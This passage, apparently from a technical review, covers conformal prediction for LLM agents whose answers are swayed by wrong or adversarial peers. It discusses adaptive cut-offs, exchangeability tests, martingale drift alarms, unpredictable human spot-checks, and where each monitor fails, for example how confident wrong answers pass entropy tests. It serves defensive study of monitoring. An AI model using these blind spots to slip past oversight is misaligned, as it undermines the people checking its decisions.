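The bound is more promising as a margin when the developer can partly predict the conditions. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues use it this way in *When Environments Shift* (2026) for a robot moving among other agents in a simulator. They train a generative model to produce trajectories for an observable condition such as traffic density, calibrate on the generated data, and add a Lévy-Prokhorov margin for the difference between generated and real behaviour.

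For language models, the observable condition could be the number of peers who agree. The developer would write synthetic transcripts with that number of agreeing peers, recalibrate on them, and add a margin for differences in wording or persuasiveness. A small margin might then be enough, but nobody has measured how much scores vary between plausible transcripts.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) strengthens this kind of guarantee. Its thresholds reach the target with high probability for the developer's actual calibration set, not only on average over calibration sets. The tests include multiple-choice questions. The method also requires a known limit on the shift, which an unpredictable peer does not provide.

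### Updating the error level as answers come in

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no limit on the shift but does need correct answers after deployment. After each question, the developer checks whether the prediction set contained the correct answer and changes the error level for the next one:

next level = current level + γ × (α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. The calibration scores stay the same, and only the rank that sets the cut-off changes. In this invented run, α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, so a covered question raises the level by 0.005 and a miss lowers it by 0.045.

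| Question | Error level used | Correct answer in the set? | Next error level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | yes | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | no | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | no | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | no | −0.030 |
| 5 | −0.030 | yes, since the set holds every answer | −0.025 |

After three misses in a row, the level is negative and the procedure keeps every answer. The level takes seven questions to become positive again, so a short attack keeps the system escalating for some time after the peers have become reliable.

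The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T questions, the level changes by γ × (αT − number of misses). It can never fall below −0.045 in this example, because a level at or below zero produces full sets, which never miss. Starting from 0.10, the level can therefore drop by at most 0.145, and dividing by γ gives

number of misses ≤ 0.10 × T + 2.9.

At most 102 misses can occur in the first 1,000 questions. This bound holds for any peers and any questions, even if an attacker sees every cut-off. No other method in this section gives as strong a guarantee with so few assumptions.

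This guarantee is weak because it applies only to coverage averaged over time. A procedure that returned every option nine times and an empty set the tenth would also meet a 90% target. Rahaman and colleagues reject adaptive methods for planning on similar grounds, because an average over time does not ensure safety at any particular moment.

Average coverage can also hide the effect of wrong peers. If all peers are wrong on one question in five, Hu and Su's figures still give an average coverage of about 90%. The updates would then not lower the cut-off, and the sets would still miss the correct answer on about a quarter of the questions with wrong peers. Using a separate level for questions where unanimous peers contradict the solo answer would help, but that group still includes both cases where the peers are right and cases where they are wrong.

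Correct answers may also be hardest to get where they matter most, because often nobody checks the answer when the system acts on a singleton. When the system escalates a question, a person answers it and the developer learns whether the set was right. Updating the cut-off only on escalated questions would leave out every wrong action. A developer should have people check a random sample of the automatic decisions too, chosen so that other agents can't predict which ones. If the correct answers take days to arrive, updates to the cut-off will be delayed by days too.

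### Testing whether new cases resemble the calibration set

A developer without correct answers can still test whether the model's output looks unusual. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, a different team from the one behind Conformal Social Choice, compute a conformal p-value for each new question from the entropy of the model's answers:

p = (1 + number of calibration questions with entropy at least as high) / (n + 1).

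The system declines to answer when p is 0.05 or less, which happens at most 5% of the time if the new question is exchangeable with the n calibration questions. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer to any question. A refined version counts a calibration question only if a prediction set computed from the others contains its correct answer, so it requires the correct answers to the calibration questions but not to the new one.

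SConU introduces the test for problems such as calibrating on one academic subject and answering questions on another, where it found large violations of the guaranteed coverage. It reports that filtering out the unusual questions brought miscoverage back under control. For exchangeable questions, the filter reduces coverage only slightly. It removes at most 5% of them, so miscoverage among the rest is at most 0.10/0.95, or 10.5%.

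Wrong peers can make this test, which flags unusually high entropy, easier to pass. In the 19-question example, the entropy of the model's answer probabilities falls from 1.07 when it is alone to 0.53 after it reads six peers who wrongly choose B. A pooled predictor might trigger the test more often, since Hu and Su's acted on far fewer questions after wrong peers. But on the questions where their predictor did act wrongly, its set had shrunk to one answer, and confident answers pass the test.

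The developer can apply the same formula to another measurement, such as how far the model's probabilities move from its solo answer after it reads its peers' answers. The comparison group would be calibration questions that the model reconsidered with neutral text. A low p-value would mean that the peers had an unusual effect, but it would not show whether they were wrong, because correct peers can move the probabilities just as far.

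#### Watching a stream of questions

A small shift may become noticeable only over hundreds of questions. A conformal martingale accumulates the evidence by betting against exchangeability. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each question by a factor that is large when the p-value p is small, for example 0.5/√p. If the questions are exchangeable, the factor averages 1, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. Starting from 1, four p-values of 0.05 in a row would raise the stake to 25 and trigger an alarm set at 20.

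To make this valid, the developer compares each case with all earlier ones and breaks ties at random. Like the single-question test, the martingale doesn't require correct answers if the measurement can be made without them. Using the score of the correct answer would monitor coverage more directly, but someone would have to supply that answer first.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combined this general kind of monitoring with a fallback in *SHIFT-JEV*. Their system monitors a stream of multiple-choice decisions for changes in the model's signals and in how often it predicts each label. They set the alarms so that at most 5% of unchanged streams trigger one. After an alarm, the system acts only below a stricter risk threshold, which they chose from calibration data with and without artificial shifts. They gave no guarantee for shifts absent from that data.

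Their comparison includes the rule of acting only when the prediction set contains a single answer. The target error rate was 10% among the questions answered. Conformal sets exceeded it in 9 to 14 of 27 tests, depending on the model, while a learned risk score with a certified threshold exceeded it in 3 to 5. Conformal sets guarantee only coverage, so missing this target does not contradict their guarantee, but it shows how poorly coverage limits the errors of automatic decisions when the data change. Switching thresholds in response to detected drift made little difference.

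In the same study, counting predicted labels detected 95% to 99% of changes in class frequency that the other detectors missed. Counting labels might catch peers who push every item towards "unsafe" in a content filter. It would probably miss peers who choose a different wrong letter on each exam question, because the frequencies of A, B, C and D would hardly change.

Empty prediction sets are another warning sign that can be detected without knowing the correct answers. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) moved network-traffic classifiers from one dataset to another without recalibrating them. Their prediction sets never contained the correct answer, even where the top answer was right 78% of the time, but the failure was detectable because 96% to 100% of the sets were empty. Wrong peers would not produce empty sets in Hu and Su's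 tests, because the cut-offs were too low to exclude the top answer.

### Guarantees over several steps

In many agent systems, one agent's output becomes the next agent's input, and a user needs every step to be right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which each step is well calibrated but the whole run is not. In the paper's experiments with runs of up to 50 steps, averaging over all runs hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

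Miscoverage can add up across steps, as it can across the rounds of a debate. With three steps at α = 0.10, up to 30% of runs could have at least one set that misses its correct answer. Dividing α by the number of steps brings this limit back to 10%, but each step must then use an α of about 0.033.

Li proves a slightly better bound under a stronger condition. If each step's set misses the correct answer in at most 10% of the runs where all earlier sets were right, then all three sets in a three-step sequence are right in at least 0.9³, or 72.9%, of runs. Calibrating each agent alone does not establish this condition, because an agent's set can contain the correct answer while the agent passes on a wrong one. The next agent may therefore be misled even when every earlier set was right.

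When the developer can run the whole chain on a shared set of calibration questions, the PASC method avoids dividing the error level α among the steps. It takes the highest score from any step of each run and calibrates a single threshold on those maxima. A new run then exceeds the threshold at one or more steps with probability at most α, provided it is exchangeable with the calibration runs. Rahaman and colleagues use the same idea to cover all time steps and all moving agents at once. Unexpected peer messages break exchangeability here, as they do for a single question.

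In tests, Li divided the error level between two steps of an intrusion-detection system, one that classified network traffic and one that named the type of attack. With 10% miscoverage allowed for the whole chain, coverage averaged 92.7% over 12 configurations. When Li audited both steps together on a large enough sample, the limit on miscoverage was 13.7% tighter than the simple sum. Combining separate audits of the steps made the limit only 0.6% tighter.

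These limits are the sum of each step's actual miscoverage in use. If wrong peers multiplied that miscoverage by 2.6 at every step, as they did for single questions at α = 0.10, a chain calibrated for a total of 10% could miss in up to 26% of runs.

Solo sets can prevent this when every agent can work from the original input, as in an intrusion-detection system where both steps read the same traffic data. Each agent computes its set before reading the others' output, with an allowed error rate of α divided by the number of steps, so the error rates sum to at most α whatever the agents later write to each other. A step whose question comes from an earlier agent has no solo answer to certify, and its guarantee depends on how well the calibration runs represent what that agent will send.
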